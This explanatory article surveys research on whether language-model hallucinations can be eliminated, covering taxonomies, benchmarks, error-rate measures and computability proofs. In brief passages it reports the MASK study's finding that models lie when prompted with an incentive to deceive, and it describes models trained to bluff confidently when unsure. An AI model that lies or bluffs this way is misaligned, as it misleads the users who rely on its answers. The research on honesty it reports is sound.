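# Can factual errors by language models be eliminated, and which errors should be fixed first?

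## Factual errors, hallucinations and what "eliminated" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use these chatbots to look things up, but some of the answers are false, and false answers tend to read like true ones.

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and they report the answers in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai is the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007.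 The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, which Kalai completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. None of the three chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT got the university right, and a machine-learning student of that period might have written a dissertation with any of the three titles.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, includes a newer test with the same outcome. In November 2025, three chatbots were asked what "PGGB" stands for. One answered with a statistical term, one with a fund on the New York Stock Exchange and one with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None mentioned the Production Guild of Great Britain.

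### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. After the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", the likely continuation is a date. Some date will have the highest probability whether or not the birthday appeared in the training text, and no step compares that date with a record of birthdays.

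The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of text as well as possible. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably behave like an assistant.

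In post-training, developers train the base model further, often on people's or other models' ratings of its answers, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and, ideally, admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues note that this stage removes some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which base models pick up from their training text. But they argue that answering "I don't know" earns no credit on the usual tests of finished models, so developers who chase high scores end up with models that guess.

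Retrieval gives the model documents or search results to answer from. It is the obvious remedy for the dissertation question, since the title is on record, but a much weaker one elsewhere. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) note in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that a model can misread what it retrieves, or fail to settle a conflict between a document and what it absorbed in training. Some questions also have no document to find, such as their example of whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. A search engine also helps little with counting. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", one DeepSeek model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. And when a search turns up nothing useful, the system must still either guess or decline to answer.

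### What counts as a hallucination

A factual error is a false statement about the world. To find one, you have to know the truth, which is harder than it sounds. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models on its author's own biography because he could tell at once which details were wrong.

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. This definition excludes gibberish, which current models rarely produce, as well as stories and guesses labelled as guesses. The term is unfortunate because these errors don't resemble human hallucinations, but it remains in common use.

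Researchers use the word "hallucination" differently. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", is asked where Holmes lives, and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarising documents would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while someone who works on general question answering would call it correct. This difference led to the common division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, roughly those that contradict the supplied material and those that conflict with the training data or the outside world. Liu and colleagues propose that researchers state, before counting hallucinations, what the reference for truth is, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two disagree.

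They also want to reserve the word "hallucination" for false pictures of the world, excluding bad planning and bluffs by a model that has learned to sound confident while unsure. But under their formal definition, a single false claim in the output is sufficient, and a bluff that turns out false contains one. It seems better to count such a bluff as a hallucination, because a person who reads the wrong dissertation title cannot tell whether the model was bluffing.

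*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes with the intent that the listener accept it. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, so the paper counts as a model's "belief" the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. The researchers first question the model in a setting that rewards a false answer, then ask three times without that pressure, and count a lie when the answer under pressure differs from the belief. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so more knowledge does not stop models from lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also separates lying from hallucination, defining hallucination as the probability of an untrue answer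 to a plain question and lying as the probability of an untrue answer when the model has an incentive to mislead. By this definition, the three chatbots were hallucinating about the dissertation, because nobody had given them an incentive to mislead.

Outdated facts are harder to classify. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a model whose training data end in September 2023 and that is asked, in late 2024, about the latest Summer Olympics. It answers Tokyo, although the Paris games are already over. They count this as a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. The distinction matters for repairs, since newer information fixes the Olympics answer but does not reduce a model's tendency to invent facts. It makes no difference to the user, and a test that only compares answers with the truth will mark both outdated and invented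 answers wrong.

Fiction that a user requests is not an error. A made-up court case is harmless in a short story, but it is a hallucination in a legal brief. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones. A sincere assertion puts a claim forward as true. An assertion is performative when both sides know the claim is not being put forward as true, as when a user asks for a persuasive essay or a role in a play.

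### Abstention, coverage and calibration

A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer, for example by outputting "I don't know". Its coverage is the share of questions that it answers definitely. Abstaining prevents a hallucination on that question but, as Bang and colleagues observe, adds no knowledge. Liu and colleagues describe an automated agent that must submit a form on a web page but has not detected the button. If the agent reports that it is unsure how to proceed, it avoids a false statement, but the form is still not submitted.

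Calibration is agreement between the probability a model assigns to its answers and how often they are right. The standard comparison is with a weather forecaster, whose forecasts of a 70% chance of rain should be followed by rain about 70% of the time. A model can be calibrated without being well informed. If it assigns a probability of 1/365 to every possible birthday of a stranger, it is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about the actual date. Calibration provides a sound basis for abstaining, because a model with trustworthy probabilities can decline to answer when they are too low. Anthropic also applies the word to phrasing, meaning that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

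### Four meanings of "eliminated"

The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*, and OpenAI's own announcement concern the same research. The announcement lists "hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, because a model can abstain. OpenAI also acknowledges there that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. The headline and the announcement disagree less than they seem to, because they use different standards for what counts as eliminating errors. At least four such standards are in use.

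The strictest meaning of "eliminated" is *no error on any possible input*. The system must return the right answer to anything anyone could type, including absurd inputs, requests to break a strong cipher, and questions about the birthday of someone who never told anybody. The proofs from computability theory that errors are inevitable use a standard of this kind.

A more practical standard is *a chance of error as small as one likes on the inputs people actually send*. For any target, such as one error in a thousand or one in a billion, it must be possible to build a system that does better. Strange inputs may still cause errors, provided they are rare enough. Engineers use this kind of standard for bridges and aircraft, and it still allows some errors. At one error in a million, a service that answers a billion questions a day gives a thousand wrong answers daily. The standard also needs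 a rule about abstention. If "I don't know" always counts as an error, questions about unrecorded birthdays keep the error rate above zero however good the system is. But a program that only ever says "I don't know" would meet the standard if abstaining never counted as an error. The sensible rule is that the system may decline questions that no available evidence settles and must answer the rest.

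"Eliminated" can also mean *no errors within a bounded domain*, such as whole-number arithmetic or the capitals of countries. Meeting this standard depends on where the boundary is drawn and whether the system can detect questions outside it.

The last standard is *no confident falsehood, with abstention allowed*. The system may decline to answer any number of questions, but what it asserts must be true. OpenAI's claim that hallucinations are "not inevitable" relies on this standard. The word "confident" weakens it, since a system that put "possibly" in front of every sentence would pass without being any more reliable.

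### A machine that never hallucinates

The two standards that allow for limits, the bounded domain and the ban on confident falsehood, are easy to meet. Kalai and colleagues describe a machine that meets both with a database of questions and correct answers, plus a calculator. It returns the stored answer if the input matches a stored question, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and the result if the input is a well-formed calculation, such as "3 + 8". It outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

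This machine answers stored questions and well-formed sums correctly and gives no answer to anything else, so it never gives a false answer. It would have done better than all three chatbots when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, because it would not have given a false one.

The machine would also be close to useless. It could not summarise a letter, translate a sentence, draft a contract, explain a diagnosis or combine two stored facts to reach a third. It may well fail to find a match if the question about gold is rephrased. Its answers are also correct only if the database is, and an entry about a head of government can be out of date after the next election. The machine does show that hallucination is not logically inevitable in a question-answering system. But hardly anyone would want such a limited system, so the more important question is how much coverage a system can keep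 as its errors approach zero.

Scoring rules can hide this loss. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions. Models gained a point for each right answer, lost a point for each wrong one and got zero for abstaining. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

### One set of answers, several error rates

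Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions. It answers 600 correctly and 100 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 300.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Coverage | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Errors per question | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Errors per answer given | 100 / 700 | 14.3% |
| Wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses | 100 / 400 | 25% |

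The last three rows all describe the same 100 mistakes, and each could be called a "hallucination rate". OpenAI uses the term for errors per question. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on a database of linked facts, reports two hallucination rates, one of which leaves abstentions out of the denominator and so measures errors per answer given. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, which in their test include partly correct answers. A company could therefore truthfully advertise this model's hallucination rate as 10% while a competitor reports it as 25%.

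If the model guesses on the 300 questions it had declined and gets 30 right, its accuracy rises from 60% to 63%, which looks like an improvement to anyone who measures only accuracy. But its wrong answers rise from 100 to 370.

The measure Jackson and colleagues use shows this clearly, rising from 25% to 100%. But a model with 990 right answers, 10 wrong ones and no abstentions also scores 100%, although its users get a wrong answer to only one question in a hundred. This is because the measure is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and doesn't reflect how often it fails. A low score can also mislead. In the first published results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, among the better ones, but an accuracy of 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions wrongly (26% of the remaining 84%), more than it answered correctly.

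## The kinds of hallucination

An error rate counts all wrong answers the same, but a miscounted letter and an invented court case have different causes and need different fixes. Researchers therefore sort hallucinations, usually by the reference the output conflicts with, by the cause of the error, or by its form in the text. Sorting by reference helps people who design tests, sorting by cause helps people who repair models, and sorting by form helps anyone who has to check a text.

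### Sorting by reference

The word "hallucination" entered the study of language models through machine translation, where, as Liu and colleagues recount, it meant a translation unrelated to the original. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations comes from work on summaries. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators check five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles. Computer systems wrote four of the five summaries, and a journalist wrote the other. They called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the article, and extrinsic if it added material that was not in the article.

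One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic hallucination, because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty but doesn't say he had held the office. Another system correctly dated the election to 2016, but this was an extrinsic hallucination because the article never gives the year.

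Because of cases like this, Maynez and colleagues distinguished faithfulness from factuality. A summary is faithful if the document supports it, and factual if it is true. They were willing to accept true additions, since a good sports report also draws on background knowledge. But more than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which added information not in the document, were wrong.

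*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave the definitions that became standard. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. If an article says that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, that is extrinsic, whether or not it is true. These definitions differ slightly from the 2020 one. Nothing in the Goldsmith article confirms or contradicts that Khan was once mayor, so the "former mayor" error is intrinsic under the 2020 definition but extrinsic under the newer one.

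Both definitions require a source to check the output against, but most questions to a chatbot come without a document. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) therefore divided hallucinations into two new groups. Factuality hallucinations conflict with facts about the world or cannot be verified. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or make the output logically inconsistent. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still uses this division.

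Bang and colleagues object that judging whether a claim is true of the world requires an outside authority, which may be hard to find or itself in dispute. They return to the older terms but define intrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the input and extrinsic ones as inconsistent with the training data. For example, if a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and asks where the document says they were held, the answer "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though the Olympics were in Paris.

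However, outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by writing questions from Wikipedia pages, which they assume nearly every large model has trained on. They also ask about things they made up, which no training data can contain.

Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that a statement can be true without support from its source, or false even though its source supports it. They also warn against comparing scores between tests that label different things. In one of their illustrations, a single prediction by a program that detects hallucinations scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the test marks errors by character, word, name or sentence.

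### Sorting by cause

Kalai and colleagues list five causes, which they take from the general theory of why classifiers make mistakes.

Some facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a person's name or career indicates their birthday, so a model can only get it right if it appeared in the training data. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, but a little-known person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. A theorem connects the error rate of base models to the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data.

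A model can also be unfit for its task. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases. It therefore makes the same prediction for both, although the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

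Kalai and colleagues put the miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" under the same heading. In tests in May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and Meta's chatbot and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 or 7. The models receive the word as tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, and conclude that V3 lacked a suitable method rather than information.

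The training text also contains falsehoods, which a model can copy. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call a false answer an *imitative falsehood* if it has a high probability under the model's training text. They contrast it with a failure to learn, such as when OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 instead of 152,643 for 1241 × 123. No popular belief explains that error. But when GPT-3 answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, it repeated something that many people have written.

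This distinction led to the prediction that larger models, which fit their training text more closely, should make fewer mistakes in arithmetic but repeat more misconceptions. Lin and colleagues tested the prediction about misconceptions with 817 questions that invite popular errors, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", and the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions with the same syntax but no misconception, so odd phrasing doesn't explain the result.

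The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. That gap is partly due to selection, since for over half of the test the researchers had discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. The gap is also out of date. Bang and colleagues consider the test saturated because its questions have entered training data, and they also found wrong answers in its key.

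The remaining two causes lie in the question. First, the question may be unlike anything in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare there, and that some models may therefore get it wrong. Second, the answer may be too hard to compute, as when a user asks a model to decrypt a message without the key. A definite answer to such a request is almost certain to be wrong.

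*HALoGEN* (2025) traces false statements back to the training data and sorts them into three groups, according to whether the data contained the correct fact, a false claim (or a true one that misleads out of context), or neither. An error can belong to both of the first two groups. For example, a model may answer that Barack Obama was born in Kenya when its training data contains both news articles giving his birthplace as Hawaii and conspiracy websites giving it as Kenya.

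### Sorting by form

Someone who checks a text sees only the form of an error, not its cause or the training data. Four forms are common.

*Invented sources and quotations.* Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT for a filing against an airline and received a precedent that didn't exist. They also collected a text about an earthquake in Turkey that names and quotes a rescue worker, but they found no evidence that this person exists.

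*Wrong attributes.* The subject is real but a date, number, place or other property is wrong, as with the year of Kalai's dissertation.

In *conflation*, the model attributes true facts about one person or company to another. This matters most when the subject is a living person. In an example from Rawte and colleagues' collection, a model quoted the head of Pfizer as calling a vaccine "a giant leap for humanity". He never said so, and the phrase echoes Neil Armstrong's words on the moon, so the error is both an invented quotation and a conflation.

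A model that *accepts a false premise* builds its output on a falsehood in the prompt. One model, given a false headline saying that mobile phone numbers were about to become public, attributed this to a right-to-information policy. Bang and colleagues tested for this by asking 13 models, none newer than 2024, about invented animals, medicines, shops and events. Llama 3.1 405B described the invented thing as real in about 7% of cases, and Mistral 7B in 86%.

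Finer lists exist for special purposes. *HalluPeer* (2026), a test for hallucinations in reviews of scientific papers, divides each of nine forms into narrower ones. For example, "number" contains "year discrepancy", which contains "citation year substitution". Researchers can use a category this specific as an instruction for planting a known error in a sound review, then see whether a detector finds it.

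### Four hard cases

The schemes agree on simple errors. They diverge on the following four.

| Output | By reference | By cause | By form |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEEPSEEK" has two Ds | Intrinsic | Model unfit for the task | Wrong attribute |
| A true sentence missing from the document being summarised | Extrinsic or intrinsic, depending on the definition | None, as there is no factual error | Unsupported addition |
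| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | Factuality hallucination, or no hallucination | Error copied from the training data | Wrong attribute |
| A real court case cited for something it does not say | Intrinsic if the judgment is in the prompt, otherwise extrinsic | Several possible | Wrong attribute or conflation |

Kalai and colleagues class the letter-counting error as intrinsic because the answer contradicts the word in the prompt. But a word's spelling is also a fact about the world, so a tester who divides errors into factuality and faithfulness could defend either label. The cause of the error is more informative here, because it indicates that the model needs a better method, not more documents.

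A true sentence that the input doesn't support, such as the one that gave 2016 as the election year, is extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues and for Ji and colleagues. Bang and colleagues call it intrinsic because they count anything the input doesn't support as inconsistent with the input. Rawte and colleagues also use "intrinsic" for some harmless additions, as when an answer correctly gives Paris as the capital of France and adds that it is the world fashion capital. Neither addition is a hallucination if the term means a plausible falsehood. A hospital summarizing a patient's file may still want no additions, because a doctor cannot tell the true ones from the false ones without reading the file.

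The popular misconception is the most disputed case. Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because the training data support it, just as they support the outdated Olympics answer, but it is one under the plain definition. The narrower definition leaves out such errors, so it would be a poor basis for telling the public how often a chatbot is wrong.

The miscited court case is the hardest to catch. The case exists, so a program that only looks up citations will pass it, and only someone who reads the judgment will notice the error. The model may have mixed up two judgments, misread the right one or copied a mistake from an article, and the sentence looks the same whichever happened.

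### Which kinds can be removed

Better reasoning can remove errors that come from an unsuitable method, such as miscounting letters, but it cannot supply facts that follow no pattern, such as a person's birthday. The model must learn these from training data or retrieve them, which is possible only if somebody recorded them. Otherwise, it can only abstain or guess.

Cleaner training text and post-training should correct misconceptions that models copy, but someone has to decide what is false. That is easy for the superstition that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, and hard where experts disagree. More varied training text leaves fewer questions unfamiliar to the model, though no developer can foresee every question. A model can't decrypt a message if the cipher is strong and the key is secret, even with better data, reasoning or retrieval, so it has to decline.

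Liu and colleagues argue that retrieval works well when the truth consists of separate facts in documents, but barely helps when the truth is the current state of a running program or a web page. Retrieval can expose an invented citation, but the model can catch a miscited case only if it understands the judgment it retrieves.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, test which remedy an error needs. They take a question that a model got wrong, rephrase it up to 30 times, and vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a trick question. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. If no variant produces the right answer or an expression of doubt, the error is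 a *confabulation*, and the model probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it.

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, and the other methods corrected almost none. The 20% is disappointing because outside knowledge is what should fix a confabulation. They suspect that the added material often doesn't contain the missing fact. The result is therefore better evidence about current methods on small models than about what retrieval could do in principle.

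Allowing the models to express doubt had a much larger effect. When the variants included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of wrongly answered questions that counted as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%. Most of the confabulations moved to a separate category for expressed uncertainty. A question went into that category if the model expressed doubt on even one variant, so the models did not reliably admit ignorance, but they were not always confident either.

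The line between the two kinds of error is not firm. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly under only 17% of the rephrasings and Llama under 13%, and some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Testing more rephrasings can also reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Still, about ten rephrasings are usually enough for the test, and few researchers try anything like it. Of the 91 papers on hallucination that Kim and colleagues reviewed, about 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never checked whether a different wording or setting would have been enough.

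### Effects on readers and grades of severity

All these schemes describe a text, its origin or its relation to some reference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) criticises the standard taxonomies for ignoring the reader. A cautiously worded falsehood that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as a confident one that the user acts on, although only the second can lead the user to a harmful decision.

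Their alternative is a ten-item questionnaire on which users rate a chatbot's factual accuracy, the reliability of its sources, its logical coherence, the honesty of its presentation and how well it responds to correction. In a trial, 193 people wrote prompts intended to provoke hallucinations and rated the answers. On a scale from −1 to +1, they gave factual accuracy 0.34, the sources 0.18 and honest presentation 0.09, so they found more fault with how the chatbots sourced and presented their claims than with the claims themselves.

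Müller and colleagues state that the scale measures perceived reliability. They did not check whether any answer was true or compare the ratings with an objective measure. This seriously limits the scale's use for finding the worst errors, because a reader who is completely convinced by a false answer will rate it highly. The scale also does not cover third parties, such as a person the answer falsely accuses.

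Rawte and colleagues had tried to grade severity three years earlier. They collected 75,000 passages from 15 models and graded the errors as mild, moderate or alarming. Mild errors are superficial in their impact, moderate ones introduce fictitious or tangential facts, and alarming ones depart radically from the topic of the prompt. Only the definition of mild refers to consequences. An account of a wedding between Elon Musk and Kamala Harris counts as alarming, although few readers would believe it. So does the claim that the Eiffel Tower commemorates a "European Civil War", although that error matters little. A drug dose that is ten times too high could not be alarming by these definitions, because it stays on topic.

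## Does computability theory make errors inevitable?

Claims that language models will always hallucinate often rest on a proof from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute with unlimited time and memory. The proof is valid, but it concerns the strictest meaning of "eliminated", which is a right answer to every possible input. It does not show how often a model errs on the questions people actually ask. If a model may decline to answer, computability theory limits how many questions it can answer but does not make false statements inevitable.

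### The diagonal proof

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) avoid having to define truth in the real world by working in a simplified one. An input is any finite string of characters. Each input has exactly one correct output, given by a function *f* that is computable, meaning that some program calculates it. A language model is also a program, and it always stops and produces an output. It is trained on examples of inputs with their correct outputs, so it passes through a series of states: untrained, trained on one example, trained on two, and so on.

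By the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if every one of these states gives a wrong output on at least one input, so a model avoids hallucinating only if it reproduces *f* perfectly after some finite amount of training. The proof that every model in a list hallucinates has four steps.

1. List the models. Programs are finite texts, so one can arrange a family of models in a numbered list, with a separate place for each training state. The family must be one that a program can list. Xu and colleagues argue that all existing models belong to such a family, because their running time grows only moderately with the length of the input.
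2. List the inputs, for example from shortest to longest and alphabetically within each length.
3. Draw a table with a row for each model and a column for each input, and enter every model's output.
4. Go down the diagonal of the table and choose, as the correct output for each input, something other than the entry on the diagonal.

The table below shows the numerical outputs of the first three models on the first three inputs. The correct output for each input is its diagonal entry (in bold) plus one.

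| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model C | 6 | 7 | **5** |
| Correct output | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Model A is wrong on Question 1, Model B on Question 2, Model C on Question 3, and so on, so the millionth model is wrong on the millionth question. The correct outputs are computable, because a program can find the model with the same number as the question, run it on that question and give a different answer. Georg Cantor used the same method in the nineteenth century to prove that no list contains all the real numbers.

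A small change to the argument gives every model infinitely many errors. For the nth question, we choose a correct output that differs from the outputs of the first n models, not only the nth. Model A is then wrong on every question, Model B on every question from the second onwards, and so on.

The proof also works for a list that contains only one model and its training states, so for every computable model there is some truth that it never fully learns. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by checking its answers, because a model with a self-checking step is still computable.

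### What the proof assumes

The proof allows the truth to be any computable function, however strange. Suppose Question 2 is "What is 1 + 1?" and Model B answers 2. The proof then defines the correct answer as 3. The theorem shows that every model is wrong under some possible truth, but not that every model is wrong about the actual truth.

Xu and colleagues try to close this gap by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. But one can construct truths that the real world does not contain, such as one in which 1 + 1 is 3. The truth constructed in their proof is also computable, so some program outside the list gets it right on every input. Their appendix includes a theorem that if the truth belongs to a family of functions that a program can list, some model can learn it perfectly from finitely many examples. One such task is returning the character at a given position in a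 string.

The proof also requires the model to answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before answering one. Once it answers a question from outside its training data, they can construct a world in which that answer is wrong. But the same argument applies to the machine with a database and a calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe. That machine's sums are right in the actual world, though its answer to 3 + 8 would be wrong in a world where the sum is 12.

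The theorem counts one wrong answer as a failure, even if nobody ever types the input that produces it. This is reasonable for a proof about perfection, but it makes the result a poor guide to reliability.

Finally, the theorem covers only models that learn solely from examples of inputs and outputs. Xu and colleagues state that it does not apply to a model that also uses a database, a search engine or a calculator, because these supply information about the truth beyond what the examples contain. They leave open how well such aids work at scale.

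Later summaries often drop these limits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes from it that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That does not follow, because infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) first strengthens the negative theorem. Xu and colleagues had already proved that models err infinitely often, but the ground truth they constructed depended on the model or on the list of models. Suzuki and colleagues construct a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. This ground truth cannot be computable, since a program that computed it would be a model without errors.

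They then ask how likely an error is. Suppose all possible inputs are numbered, and users send the first with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 inputs and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that a given input produces one is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can bring the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes, whatever the truth is and whatever inputs people tend to send. The theorem has three conditions:

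- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask later.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. If the only acceptable answer to a question about an unrecorded birthday is "I don't know", the training data must give that answer.
- There are enough training examples.

Even then, the guarantee holds only with high probability, because an unlucky draw of training examples can always leave gaps. To calculate in advance how many examples are enough, developers must also know, for any given length, a minimum for the share of inputs that are no longer than that. Without this, some finite number of examples is still enough, but nobody can know the number beforehand.

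The proof uses a program that memorises every training question and its answer. The program returns the stored answer when a question comes up again, and otherwise returns an empty string. Very long inputs are rare, and with enough training data the program will have seen nearly all the shorter ones that people send.

The amount of data needed can be impossibly large. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, even using only 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid needing data that grows exponentially with string length. A practical method has to exploit regularities in language and in the world, which they deliberately do not assume in their theorem.

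The result therefore does not show that anyone can build a nearly error-free chatbot, and Suzuki and colleagues do not claim that it does. They attribute hallucinations that cause trouble in practice to the data or the algorithm, not to the diagonal argument. That conclusion seems right. Computability theory rules out eliminating errors if that means building a model that is right on every possible input, but not if it means making the chance of error as small as one likes.

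A similar distinction appears in a different mathematical setting, where an algorithm sees more and more examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of languages, every algorithm must make infinitely many errors, but some algorithm can keep them rare enough that their share of its output approaches zero.

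### A world that does not resemble the training data

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts that the theorems of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli are formally valid but rejects their setting. Bowen Xu describes a tester who asks a model for 1 + 1. The model answers 2 and the tester insists on 3. After retraining, the model answers 3 and the tester insists on 4. Eventually the tester marks even "I don't know" as wrong. We learn nothing about the model from such errors. The comparison is slightly unfair because the truth in the diagonal proof never changes, although it is defined to contradict the model's outputs.

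Bowen Xu also points out that real inputs and outputs have a limited length, so there are finitely many of them. In principle, a training set could contain them all, and every error would then be avoidable. This is a good reply to the theorem, but it doesn't help developers, because there are too many possible strings of even 20 characters to include in a training set. Another objection is that most questions have several acceptable answers, and that "I don't know" should not automatically count as an error.

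Bowen Xu still concludes that hallucination is inevitable, but for a different reason. In an "open world", the tasks a system may face have no fixed limits, and the future need not resemble the past. Bertrand Russell's turkey, fed at the same time every day, expects to be fed as usual on the day it is slaughtered. A language model likewise has to generalise from finite experience, and no amount of past data guarantees that its generalisations will hold.

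Hallucinations therefore fall into two types. In the first, the model contradicts a fact in its training data, and further training can in principle correct the error. In the second, the model generalises wrongly to a case that the data did not contain. Bowen Xu considers only the second type inevitable, and adds that a separate error-detecting program would not solve the problem, because it too would have to generalise to new cases.

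Bowen Xu disagrees with Suzuki and colleagues about whether the training data represent the questions that will come later, but agrees that errors can become rare when they do. The data largely represent later questions about arithmetic but not those about news, new products and new laws, so Xu's objection matters more in practice than anything in the diagonal proof.

But the argument proves only that generalisations are not guaranteed to be correct, and a system can avoid stating falsehoods by abstaining where it has no guarantee. Bowen Xu replies that a system which answers only what it has memorised would be no better than a database search. For example, a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. However, that answer follows logically from the two facts, so a cautious system could give it without risk. It would have to abstain only on questions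 whose answers it can only guess at from experience.

### Abstention and the limit on coverage

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, examines how much of the mathematical limit remains when a system may abstain. The system responds to questions of the form "Does *x* belong to the set *S*?" with Yes, No or Abstain. A wrong Yes or No is a hallucination, and a system is *sound* if it never hallucinates. It *covers* a group of questions if it answers each one Yes or No.

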